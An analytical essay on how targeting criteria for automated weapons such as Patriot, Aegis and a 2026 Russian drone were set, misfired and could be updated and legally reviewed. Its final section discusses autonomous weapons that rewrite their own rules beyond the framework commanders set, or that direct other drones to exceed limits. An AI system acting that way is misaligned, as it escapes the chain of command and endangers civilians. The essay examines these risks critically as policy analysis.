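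When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews began using it in the 1991 Gulf War because intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complex for a person to control each step. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but Patriot shot none down, and the Army came to rely on the mode. Hawley warned against this reliance in 1992, without success. His main complaint is that the automatic mode was nearly all or nothing, with few points at which operators could influence an engagement. In a catalogue, it would be one broad entry that the crew could only switch on or off.

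### The Tornado over Kuwait

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw it on their radar display as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar signals, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query used to identify friendly aircraft (IFF, for "identification friend or foe") and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence. Their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

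The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. Patriot's software identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were "very broad" because the programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria when it began its descent. The board thought they should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq.

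The summary does not give the criteria, but invented numbers can show the difference. Suppose anti-radiation missiles worldwide dive at angles between 4 and 60 degrees, and Iraq's dive at 30 to 50. A jet descending at 5 degrees would meet the worldwide criterion but not the Iraqi one. But if Iraq had secretly bought a missile that dives at 20 degrees, software using the narrower criterion would not have recognised it, and the crew might have died. How far a force can safely narrow such an entry depends on how well it knows the enemy's weapons.

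The board named broad criteria as one of eight contributory factors. Another was the rules of engagement for anti-radiation missiles, which it judged not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the software had misclassified. A third was the crew's training, which had focused on generic threats instead of Iraqi ones or false alarms and had taught them to engage early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it.

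A better list of criteria would not have removed the remaining factors:

- The battery was operating on its own. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.
- The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. A reply would have prevented the shooting.
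- The planners of the return routes had not taken the positions of the Patriot batteries into account.
- The instructions for aircrew on flying without IFF were misleading.

The American investigation put more weight on the aircraft. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that officials at US Central Command, which ran the war, said the failed transponder had led Patriot to misidentify the Tornado. They also found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British board agreed about the crew but concluded that the rules were part of the cause. That is probably right, since the crew did what the rules allowed and two allies died.

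### Launchers on standby

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders tried to make the automatic mode safer by having the batteries put their launchers on standby, according to Hawley. The software could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready", which gave people time for a second look.

On 2 April 2003, two US Navy F/A-18 jets flew near Karbala on their way back to their aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) recounts Central Command's findings. One Patriot battery mistook a jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also designated the jet as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was aimed at the battery itself. Each report made the others seem more credible.

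According to Hawley, the officer in charge at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," because he wanted the batteries to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired. The missile killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

In the Post's simpler account of the official summary, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley's version is more useful because it explains how a cautious order could have this result, and because he later led the Army's work on what had gone wrong with Patriot's operators. He is sympathetic to the crews, though, and thought it unfair that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer.

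If Hawley is right, the extra restriction caused the software to treat an ordinary order, "ready", as "fire" when the person who gave it meant "prepare to fire". A layered catalogue could create the same misunderstanding whenever one headquarters lifts a restriction without knowing which permissions are active below it. The entry would have to state what the machine will do as soon as the restriction ends.

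The agreement between the two batteries also gave less assurance than it seemed to. Hawley attributes the false missile track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. Suppose each of two radars shows a false missile once in 1,000 hours. If their errors are independent, both will show one in the same hour about once in a million hours. If the same interference affects both, they could show one together nearly once in 1,000 hours. A catalogue that requires two sensors to agree should therefore also require that they are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

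### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and counted three "friendly fire" incidents. In one, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery because its crew mistook the battery for an enemy missile system.

The board found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. It also found that air-defence systems shared too little data, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". It considered Patriot's operating protocol poorly suited to the war. The protocol was largely automatic, which would suit a heavy missile attack, but batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

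These figures help to explain why broad criteria were so dangerous. Suppose Patriot's combined criteria for all types of missile wrongly classified one friendly sortie in 10,000 as a missile. Over 41,000 sorties, this would produce about four false alarms alongside nine real missiles, so nearly a third of all alarms would be false. If narrower criteria reduced the error to one sortie in 100,000, only about 4 per cent of alarms would be false. But if they also missed one of the nine missiles, that missile might hit a camp full of soldiers. Against an enemy that launched 900 missiles, the broad criteria would still cause about four false alarms, but almost every alarm would be real. The right breadth therefore depends on the campaign as well as the weapon, which supports the board of inquiry's wish for criteria based on Iraq.

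The Defense Science Board recommended more oversight and control by operators, better IFF and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists changes the Army had already made, including satellite radios for battalion headquarters and software that better classified objects in the air. In Britain, the head of Strike Command recommended an IFF check for every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board expected a successor to absorb Patriot by about 2015, but the United States pulled out of that programme, and Patriot is still in service.

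The remark in the forum's minutes is accurate about Patriot's performance against missiles. The board judged eight of the nine interceptions successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the missiles did any damage. The remark is wrong about friendly aircraft. It is not much reassurance that humans perform the critical functions, because a human crew fired at the Tornado after a minute's thought, relying on a label from the software.

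### How crews set Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis system, which combines radar, computers and missiles to defend ships, gives its users finer control than Patriot's automatic mode did. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists both systems among the weapons that can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a human firing each shot. Aegis crews can define many of those conditions in "doctrine statements".

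A US Navy specification for combat-system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, describes the general function. Operators insert doctrine by hand "to adjust and select automated system reactions" to threats and tactical conditions. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes in his 2018 book *Army of None* how this works on Aegis ships. In outline:

1. The crew write a condition in terms the system can measure, such as a track's distance, direction, altitude, speed and IFF reply.
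2. They choose the response. The system may alert an operator, prepare an engagement for a human to approve, or fire by itself unless a human stops it. Sailors call the last setting "auto-special".
3. They store the statement and activate it when the captain thinks the situation calls for it.
4. The software compares each track with the active statements.
5. A separate switch lets the crew block all launches, whatever the statements permit.

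A library of stored statements, from which a ship activates a few, is probably the closest existing counterpart to a layered catalogue. The following statements are illustrative:

- Narrow: "Engage a track that is approaching below 1,000 feet at more than 500 knots, is within 15 nautical miles and gives no friendly IFF reply."
- Broad: "Engage any track from the Iranian coast that is approaching, is within 20 nautical miles and does not answer warnings."

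| Track, within 15 nautical miles and approaching | Narrow statement | Broad statement |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-ship missile at 50 feet and 550 knots | Engage | Engage |
| Enemy fighter with bombs at 10,000 feet and 500 knots | Do not engage | Engage |
| Airliner at 12,000 feet and 380 knots whose crew do not answer | Do not engage | Engage |

Under the narrow statement, the system would not fire on the airliner or the fighter, so the crew would have to deal with the fighter themselves. Captains who want both protections can have the system fire automatically when a target fits the narrow statement and, when it fits only the broad one, alert an operator, who then needs to tell the fighter from the airliner.

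Scharre argues that Aegis's "full auto-special" setting is much less risky with people present. In the U.S. Army interview *Critical thinking with Paul Scharre*, he rejects the argument that Aegis shows automatic weapons are nothing new. He says a fairer comparison would be a ship that the crew had set to "full auto-special", pointed at enemy territory and abandoned. The safety record of doctrine statements comes from ships whose crews could switch the statements off, so it is weak evidence about the safety of a drone that is out of contact.

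### Seven minutes on the USS Vincennes

The American Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, with some 290 people on board, on 3 July 1988, even though people were operating the ship's weapons. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran also used for military aircraft. The airliner flew towards the ship on a scheduled route to Dubai, and the ship's captain turned the firing key about seven minutes after takeoff.

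The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the crew's memories with the ship's data tapes. The tapes showed an airliner in its assigned corridor, climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian-type IFF code. The ship's Aegis system had worked as designed, and its sensor data were accurate. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff pointed out that Aegis was never meant to identify types of aircraft. People had to make that judgment, and they made several errors.

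An operator picked up a military IFF code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had set his equipment to query the area around Bandar Abbas, and this setting did not follow the airliner as it flew away, so the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. After he announced an F-14, most of the others accepted the identification, although one officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial.

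Then a petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although his console would have shown it climbing. The officer who advised the captain on air defence had the same information in front of him, but trusted his colleague and did not check it. The captain was following the gunboats on a large screen that could not show altitude in real time.

The American task force also applied a very broad criterion. Its internal directives required crews to identify all tracks from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", which covered every airliner that left Bandar Abbas. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, ordered a correction after the shooting.

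Crist thought the last false altitude report may have been pivotal, but the chairman doubted that it was decisive. He also thought the crew would probably have acted the same way without the F-14 label, because the aircraft would still have counted as "assumed hostile". If he was right, the broad criterion did more harm than the operator's mistake. But he was defending the captain and put most of the blame on Iran, so he had reason to play down the errors on board. Either way, the settings of Aegis did not cause the shooting. If Aegis had been set to fire automatically under the narrow statement in the table, it would not have fired at Flight 655.

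The chairman recommended showing on the main screen whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and the Navy later funded a research programme on decisions under stress. These measures have not ended such errors. On 22 December 2024 in the Red Sea, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 after its crew mistook the jet for one of the anti-ship missiles that Yemen's Houthi movement was firing at American ships. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes a radio call, "Stop shooting at us." TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that a missile also narrowly missed a second jet. According to Seawaves, the Navy's findings include a lack of integrated training. Better criteria cannot make up for this lack of training if a crew disbelieves or misreads the data.

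### When forces hold fire too long

There is less evidence of the opposite failure, in which tight rules or settings prevent a needed response. A jet wrongly shot down leaves wreckage and prompts an inquiry. When rules delay a shot and the enemy kills soldiers, nobody can know whether an earlier shot would have saved them.

On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The crew had tracked the jet but did not fire at it or at the missiles. The ship's Phalanx, an automatic gun for shooting down missiles at the last moment, was on standby.

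However, the Navy's inquiry, under Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, found that the rules of engagement were sufficient for the crew to warn the jet and, if necessary, defend the ship before taking the first hit. It blamed the captain and his watch officers for failing to use that authority. The Stark case is therefore evidence that a weapon left in a restrictive setting can be useless in a surprise attack, but weak evidence against tight rules.

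The Navy clarified its rules anyway after the Stark attack. In his endorsement of the Vincennes investigation, the chairman explains that the revised rules stressed that commanders did not have to wait until someone shot at them. The Vincennes shot down the airliner less than fourteen months after the Stark attack. Nobody can show that the revised rules caused this, and the captain was also under attack from gunboats. But the sequence suggests that a force correcting one kind of error may risk another, especially if its crews hear mainly about the most recent disaster.

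Afghanistan was a larger test of tighter rules. In July 2009, General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO-led forces there, issued a tactical directive that told leaders to limit air strikes on houses and other places where civilians were likely to be. Troops could still call for strikes in self-defence if they had no other option. The directive set a standard with an exception and left the decision to commanders.

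The UN mission in Afghanistan attributed 828 civilian deaths to Afghan government and international forces in 2008, 596 in 2009 and 440 in 2010, even though the fighting grew more intense. The directive was in force for only half of 2009, and commanders had also tightened earlier guidance, so it was not the only cause of the decline.

It is harder to tell whether the directive put the troops at greater risk. American deaths rose from 155 in 2008 to more than 300 in 2009, but the number of American troops in the country also roughly doubled. Many of the deaths were from roadside bombs, which have little to do with limits on air strikes. The directive may also have protected soldiers. In 2010, Condra and colleagues estimated that an incident in which international forces killed two civilians led on average to about six additional attacks in the district over the next six weeks.

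Soldiers complained that the directive made their work more dangerous, and the ambush at Ganjgal became the best-known example. On 8 September 2009, insurgents trapped American advisers and Afghan troops in a valley, and officers at the operations centre did not provide the artillery support they asked for. Five Americans died. The military's investigation blamed negligent leadership at the operations centre, though early reports had blamed the directive's new limits. The directive's exception for self-defence would have done little for the men in the valley if officers elsewhere were slow to act on it.

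When General David Petraeus took over from McChrystal in 2010, he kept the aim of protecting civilians but barred subordinate commanders from tightening the directive without his approval. A layered catalogue usually lets each level remove permissions. Petraeus's change suggests that forces may need to stop lower levels from removing some permissions, such as self-defence, out of excess caution.

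### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

All these cases involve people who could have stopped the weapon. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone hit a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, apparently after choosing its own target there. Outlook India (2026) and Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026) both retell a New York Times investigation, so they do not independently confirm each other, and some of their claims are better supported than others.

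| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The drone carried a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that can run image recognition | Wreckage |
| It had no parts for remote piloting | Wreckage, as Help Net Security retells the report |
| Its software recognised targets in camera images | What the software "appeared" to do, according to the people who examined it |
| It selected the station's propane tanks | Investigators' belief |
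| Russia intended it to select its own target | Inference; no public Russian confirmation |

The computer alone is weak evidence, because the same model of computer can help a drone navigate without choosing a target. The drone's lack of parts for remote piloting is stronger evidence that nobody steered it at the end of its flight. But a drone without a pilot might still fly to a target that a human has chosen, using coordinates or a stored photograph. The software is the most important evidence. The experts who interpreted it were mostly Ukrainian officials and specialists, who know these weapons well but belong to one side in the war.

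It is also unclear how much the humans had decided. Outlook India reports that operators directed the drone towards the petrol station, while Help Net Security reports that they programmed it to fly to the area. If they chose the station, the software decided only which part of it to hit, so the permission covered a small space, but the target was probably a civilian object. If they chose only the area, the software may have had a much broader permission, such as "attack fuel tanks". Recognition software can identify a propane tank, but not whether the tank supplies an army or local drivers.

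A tighter list of targets could have prevented the strike if a vague entry led the drone to the station, but not if the operators wanted to hit it, because a specific catalogue can also make an unlawful order more precise. Investigators would need the drone's target list and the operators' instructions to tell which happened, and neither is public.

### Two in 41,000 or two in eleven

One well-documented case is enough to show that a fault is possible. The Tornado inquiry shows that criteria written for missiles worldwide can match a friendly jet flying home, and Hawley's account of the F/A-18 explains how a safety setting can make a weapon fire when the order was only to prepare. Anyone drafting a catalogue can check for both faults without knowing how common they are.

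The cases cannot show how often broad or narrow criteria fail. Patriot wrongly shot down two aircraft in about 41,000 coalition sorties, or 0.005 per cent. Hawley counts the same losses as two of 11 engagements, or 18 per cent. A pilot might care more about the lower figure and a battery commander about the higher one, but neither can be used to predict the error rate in another war. The 11 engagements were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the true share of wrong ones could plausibly be anything from 2 to 52 per cent. They also don't allow a comparison between broad and narrow criteria. The criteria that the board of inquiry found too broad were those for anti-radiation missiles, which only the Tornado met. Patriot classified the other ten targets, including the F/A-18, as ballistic missiles.

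The selection of cases adds to the problem. Armed forces investigate when a missile hits friendly forces or an airliner, but are less likely to do so when a crew with narrow criteria correctly holds fire on a jet or an alert operator overrules the software in time. Some findings also stay secret, including the Defense Science Board's full report.

Forces could run their own radar tracks of 41,000 friendly flights through both broad and narrow criteria and count how many each set would have labelled as missiles. Measuring how many real missiles each set would miss is harder, because real missiles are rare. If narrow criteria recognised all nine Iraqi missiles of 2003, testers could be 95 per cent confident only that the criteria would miss fewer than about 28 per cent of similar missiles. A ministry can therefore learn fairly precisely how many friendly aircraft a narrow entry would spare,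 but it would largely be guessing at the risk to the people it is supposed to defend.

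## How fast a catalogue can be changed when conditions change

A ministry that has misjudged a threat can still correct the catalogue entry if somebody notices the mistake and the correction reaches the weapon in time. Quick correction matters most for specific catalogues, because they go out of date sooner than broad ones. If staff can replace entries overnight, a specific catalogue limits a force's flexibility only a little.

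### What makes an entry obsolete

At a symposium in May 2025, lawyers and engineers discussed an enemy who puts tyres on tanks, so that targeting software no longer recognises them. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, by the US Army lawyers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, uses the scenario to argue that forces need to update such weapons in the field quickly, "sometimes in hours". Tyres are only one of several things that can overtake an entry. The narrow entry for 14 May, which covers SA-22s in area C with their radar on, could fail in these ways:

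| Change | Effect | What has to be corrected |
|---|---|---|
| The enemy brings in a new air-defence vehicle | The software ignores it | The permission, the training images and the tests |
| Crews set up dummies with radar transmitters | The software marks dummies as hostile | The training images or the list of sensors |
| Jammers falsify satellite positions | The software misjudges whether a vehicle is inside area C | The way the drone finds its position |
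| Refugees move into area C | The entry still fits the vehicle but not its surroundings | The area, the hours or the whole permission |

Refugees can arrive within hours, and they are in the most danger from an outdated permission to attack. A planner can respond by redrawing the area where attacks are permitted, without changing the software. An enemy takes months or years to introduce a new vehicle, but updating the software to recognise it is also slow, because engineers need pictures of it first.

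A force can also suspend an entry long before it has a better one. If the link works, the commander can withdraw the permission with one message and let operators do the searching until the software can tell dummies from SA-22s.

### From a request to a working update

A full correction can involve six steps:

1. Someone notices that the entry no longer fits and reports it.
2. A commander requests new ROE, if the old ones don't cover the change, and a higher authority approves them.
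3. Engineers collect new data and retrain the software.
4. Testers check the new version.
5. Lawyers review it, if it counts as a modified weapon.
6. The new version reaches every weapon that needs it.

Armed forces publish procedures for several of these steps, but seldom say how long they take. Persi Paoli and Afina note that some rules of engagement are adapted during an operation, and that a fixed hierarchy determines who may request and authorise the change. Two older cases suggest how long such changes can take.

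On 2 May 1982, the British war cabinet changed the rules of engagement to let a submarine attack the Argentine cruiser General Belgrano outside the exclusion zone around the Falklands. The task force commander pressed for the change early that morning, ministers approved it around midday, and the submarine sank the ship the same day, killing 323 people. Even a change decided at the highest political level can therefore take only hours. But this one applied to a human crew, who didn't need retraining or a software test before acting on it.

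The second case concerns Patriot's software in the Gulf War. An error in its timekeeping grew the longer the system ran, until the radar searched for incoming missiles in the wrong place. According to a 1992 report by the US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, the Army received Israeli data showing the fault on 11 February 1991 and released corrected software on 16 February. The correction reached the battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia on 26 February, a day after an Iraqi missile hit a barracks there and killed 28 American soldiers.

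The Army thus took five days to correct the program and ten to deliver it. In the meantime it warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The Dhahran battery had been running for more than 100 hours. A stopgap warning like this needed above all to give a limit in hours, so that the crew would know when to restart the computer and reset the error.

Networks can deliver software faster today, but recognition software adds the work of collecting data and testing. If testers can stage 20 trials a day with real vehicles, the 300 error-free trials behind a claimed error rate below about 1 per cent take 15 days. Add one day for authorisation, six for new images and retraining, and eight for the legal review and delivery, and the update takes 30 days. (All of these figures are invented.)

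Testing is the longest step in this example and the most tempting to shorten. Thirty trials would take a day and a half but would give much weaker evidence. A computer can run through 300 recorded images in minutes, but this helps only if someone has 300 independent pictures of tanks covered in tyres. Three hundred frames from one flight past one tank are not independent, because the same light and angle may cause the same mistake in all of them.

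### The share of time an entry is wrong

A simple model shows what a delay costs. Suppose that conditions stay the same for T days on average before a change makes an entry wrong, and that a correction takes L days. One cycle then lasts L + T days, and the entry is wrong for L of them:

share of time out of date = L / (L + T)

If an entry stays accurate for 60 days and then takes 30 days to update, it is out of date 33 per cent of the time. If staff cut the update time to 3 days, the share falls to about 5 per cent.

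The formula assumes that conditions do not change while the staff are working. If the enemy can change tactics again in that time, and the staff then have to start over, a correction takes an average of L × exp(L/T) days instead of L. With T at 60 and L at 30, that is about 49 days, and the share rises from 33 to 45 per cent. With L at 3, the share hardly changes. Slow updates are therefore worse than the simple formula suggests.

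Other assumptions matter too:

- L has to run from the day conditions change, not from the day someone notices. An unnoticed change can add weeks.
- The model treats an entry as either right or wrong. An entry that misses one tank in ten because of tyres may still be useful.
- It covers one entry. If a mission depends on ten entries, each out of date 5 per cent of the time and independently of the others, at least one of them is out of date about 40 per cent of the time.
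- It assumes that T doesn't depend on L. An enemy who sees that tyres work for only three days may try something else sooner. If T then drops from 60 to 20 days, the share is 13 per cent and not 5.

The formula also leaves out what happens while an entry is wrong. If the software overlooks tanks with tyres, the force loses flexibility until the update arrives. If it attacks dummies, it wastes missiles. If refugees have moved into the area, even an hour's wait for the update may be too long because the software could attack them.

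### Six weeks in Ukraine

McKee and Colclough describe the war in Ukraine as a cycle in which each side's innovation quickly provokes one from the other, but they do not say how long the cycle takes. When Britain and Ukraine agreed in June 2025 to share battlefield technology, the British government put the average cycle for drone technology at six weeks. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told a congressional subcommittee in 2024 that Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, had at first hit its target 70 per cent of the time in Ukraine, but only 6 per cent of the time after six weeks of Russian adaptation. He estimated that a new weapon stays at its best for only about two weeks.

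The table applies the model to these two periods and, for comparison, to the 60 days from above. In each cell, the first figure comes from the simple formula and the second allows for staff having to start over.

| Conditions change every | Update takes 30 days | Update takes 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 33% / 45% | 5% / 5% |
| 42 days | 42% / 59% | 7% / 7% |
| 14 days | 68% / 95% | 18% / 21% |

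If conditions changed every two weeks, a force that needed a month for each update would almost never have a correct entry. The Pentagon's 30-day goal for adopting new AI models, though fast for arms procurement, would be too slow against an enemy that adapted at that pace.

The comparison probably exaggerates the problem for most entries. The British figure describes drone technology in general and Patt's describes mainly the effect of jamming, so neither measures how often recognition software stops working. Radio frequencies and decoys may change every six weeks, but the silhouette of an SA-22 does not, and the ban on leaving area C needs no update as long as the drone can find its position. Forces could therefore keep slow-changing entries in a general catalogue and leave blanks for fast-changing ones, to be filled in for each mission. This is a further argument for layers, but only if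 staff can fill in the blanks without going through the whole procedure.

### When an update makes a new weapon

Whether an update requires a legal review depends on what counts as a modification. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review any "new" weapon. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its own policy requires a legal review of all new or modified weapons. McKee and Colclough explain that, under the US Army's regulation, the original legal opinion is no longer valid if soldiers modify a weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or expected effects.

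A similar French rule, cited in the Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* (2021), requires a fresh review when innovations change a weapon's functions enough to call the earlier opinion into question. *The weapon that changes after you field it*, by barristers at Pump Court Chambers, applies the idea to software and argues that an update can make a system new if it changes how the system selects or engages targets.

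By this standard, the amount of new code is a poor guide to whether a change matters legally. Engineers can rewrite the whole map display without any legal consequence. Retraining may alter only the numbers inside the recognition model and leave the code and the catalogue entries unchanged, yet the weapon may then attack different objects. Suppose engineers retrain the software on tanks covered in tyres. It now finds nine out of ten of them, but it also mistakes lorries loaded with old tyres for tanks. The intended use is unchanged, but the weapon may now attack lorry drivers. McKee and Colclough want the Army to define more strictly when retraining on new enemy tactics requires a new review.

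One possible definition would set limits at the first review. For example, lawyers could approve any later version that adds no type of target, removes no safeguard and wrongly marks no more than 6 per cent of civilian lorries. Testers would have to compare each version with those limits and not just with its predecessor, because twenty updates that each add only 0.2 percentage points would raise an error rate of 5 per cent to 9 per cent. Testers would also have to repeat the old tests, since software that has learned to recognise tanks with tyres may have become worse at recognising tanks without them.

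Several proposals would replace the single review with a continuous one. Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), compare buying some military AI to buying a service rather than goods, because developers have to keep changing it to keep it safe and effective. A single review at a fixed point in procurement is poorly suited to this, so they want states to plan reviews across the whole sequence of versions. Germany's defence ministry (BMVg) goes further towards automation and wants an automatic process for monitoring risks, testing and validating, including any retraining. Its staff would design the process once, and individual projects would then submit it for certification.

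Such a process could save days on every update, but automatic tests find only the faults for which someone has supplied test data. If the test data predates the tyres, software that misses half the enemy's tanks because of them would still pass. Certifying the process therefore does not show that the latest version works against the enemy's most recent countermeasure.

An expiry date would at least force someone to look again. Experts surveyed for *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (Nadibaidze, 2025) suggested limiting how long a system may operate without a new review or test. One also proposed contracts that entitle the armed forces to free modifications when changed conditions reduce human control, so that they do not have to pay the manufacturer to repair a system that no longer works as designed. Neither idea makes an individual update faster, but an expiry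 date shortens the time a mistake can go unnoticed, which is part of L.

### Who may change an entry

Every additional signature makes it take longer to change the catalogue. In the US Army, one office, the National Security Law Division, usually reviews weapons on behalf of the Army's chief lawyer. McKee and Colclough call this a "single point of failure" that cannot keep pace with innovation at the front. If ten brigades each submit one modification a week and the office can review only eight a week, the backlog grows by two a week. After eight weeks, 16 cases are waiting, and a new one has to wait two weeks before its review begins.

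McKee and Colclough offer three remedies. Legal advisers in the units could write a preliminary review, and higher levels would approve it as the weapon matures. The central office could review the basic system once and let the lawyers of a theatre command, which runs the war in one region, review certain modifications. Or the office could set up a fast-track board and use software to pick out the urgent cases.

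The second remedy looks the most promising, because lawyers in the theatre know the traffic and the enemy's tricks, while the central review still limits what they may approve. But it creates several versions of one weapon. If two theatres retrain the same drone differently and one lends its drones to the other, the borrowers may rely on permissions that no longer match the software. A lawyer who works beside a commander in a hurry may also find it harder to refuse. Under the third remedy, the screening software could wrongly put an urgent case at the back of the queue, and no lawyer would see it in time.

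The Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the French armed forces minister, says that commanders may change an assigned mission and that only the chain of command may change the targets of a mission in progress. It says a change to a weapon's field of use has to go through a regulated technical and operational process. In a layered catalogue, a commander could move area C two kilometres north, but could not use software in snow if it had been tested only in summer.

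In urgent situations, the committee wants the chain of command to receive an alert and explicitly validate any new framework for the weapon's use. The delay depends largely on who that is, since "chain of command" can mean a captain or a general. In its later advice, in the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Opinion on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, the committee favours decisions at whatever level can judge the situation in time, as long as that level reports them upwards. It also recommends that commanders and their delegates be able to adjust how far a function is automated. Switching a weapon from "attack" to "propose targets" is one of the quickest amendments, since it needs no new data. Stored alternatives, like the doctrine statements on Aegis ships, are almost as quick, but they cover only changes that someone foresaw.

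Speed and control conflict less if restricting what the catalogue permits needs lower-level approval than expanding it. A lieutenant who sees refugees should be able to shrink an area at once, because they could be killed while the lieutenant waits for a general's approval. A request to add a type of target can usually wait for someone with a wider view. Permissions that protect the force's own people are the exception, as with Petraeus's rule in Afghanistan.

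### Machines that change their own rules

An amendment would be fastest if the machine made it itself. If a drone could determine in flight that the objects covered in tyres are tanks, L would shrink to minutes, and the drone would not need a radio link to receive the update.

France's Defence Ethics Committee says the country should not use, build or export "lethal autonomous weapon systems". It reserves this term for weapons that are programmed to be able to change their own rules of operation, particularly on attacking targets, beyond the framework set for them, and that act without a commander's assessment of the situation. A "partially autonomous" weapon may identify and attack targets by itself, but only within the limits of space and time and under the conditions that the command has set. It must not depart from them without the chain of command, nor give another weapon a mission that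 does. Without this last rule, one drone in a swarm could order another to exceed the limits. A 2024 French submission to the UN likewise says that fully autonomous lethal weapons would be contrary to sufficient human control.

The committee argues that a weapon that rewrites its rules breaks the chain of command, and that nobody can be sure it will still comply with humanitarian law. It adds that such a weapon would violate the French constitutional principle that the political leadership must have the armed forces freely at its disposal, an argument that other countries may not share. The committee also warns that a weapon that learns during a mission may behave in unexpected ways, and that soldiers may have trained with a version that no longer exists. The 300 trials before take-off would also have tested an earlier version.

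An enemy could exploit the learning too. If a drone learns that the vehicles around a radio jammer are usually military, an enemy could make it mistake buses for military vehicles just by putting a jammer in a bus depot.

The committee acknowledges that a weapon that adapts to an urgent situation has a tactical advantage, and that in exceptional cases a commander might find it acceptable for a weapon to override its specifications. Hostile states or terrorists may build such weapons anyway, so the committee supports research into defences against them. If an enemy changed tactics every hour, no human procedure could keep up, and a force that relied on one would have to fight with outdated catalogue entries or switch the weapon off.

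The opinion somewhat blurs this line by saying that partially autonomous weapons may carry learning software that can change their rules during a mission, which by its own definition would seem to make them fully autonomous. It adds that the chain of command prevails in this case too. The two passages are consistent if the software may work out a new rule but a human has to approve it before it takes effect. The committee would also keep machine learning off-line, with engineers retraining the software between missions, but it asks for clearly specified conditions under which the software could learn during a mission.

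Keeping learning off-line matters because a recognition model that adjusts itself in flight can change what a catalogue entry covers without changing its wording. For example, the software may start to apply the label "SA-22" to other vehicles. A ban on changing rules therefore has to include the model that determines which objects the rules cover.

Two weaker forms of self-amendment avoid most of these objections. A drone could propose a change, for example by sending an officer three pictures and asking whether tanks with tyres count as tanks. The officer could answer in minutes, though perhaps too readily. Or the drone could tighten its own limits within the framework that humans gave it, for example by ceasing to attack when it meets far more civilian vehicles than the planners expected. The enemy could exploit this by driving a column of empty lorries into the valley, and the SA-22s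 would then survive, but the drone would not kill anyone under a permission it had given itself.
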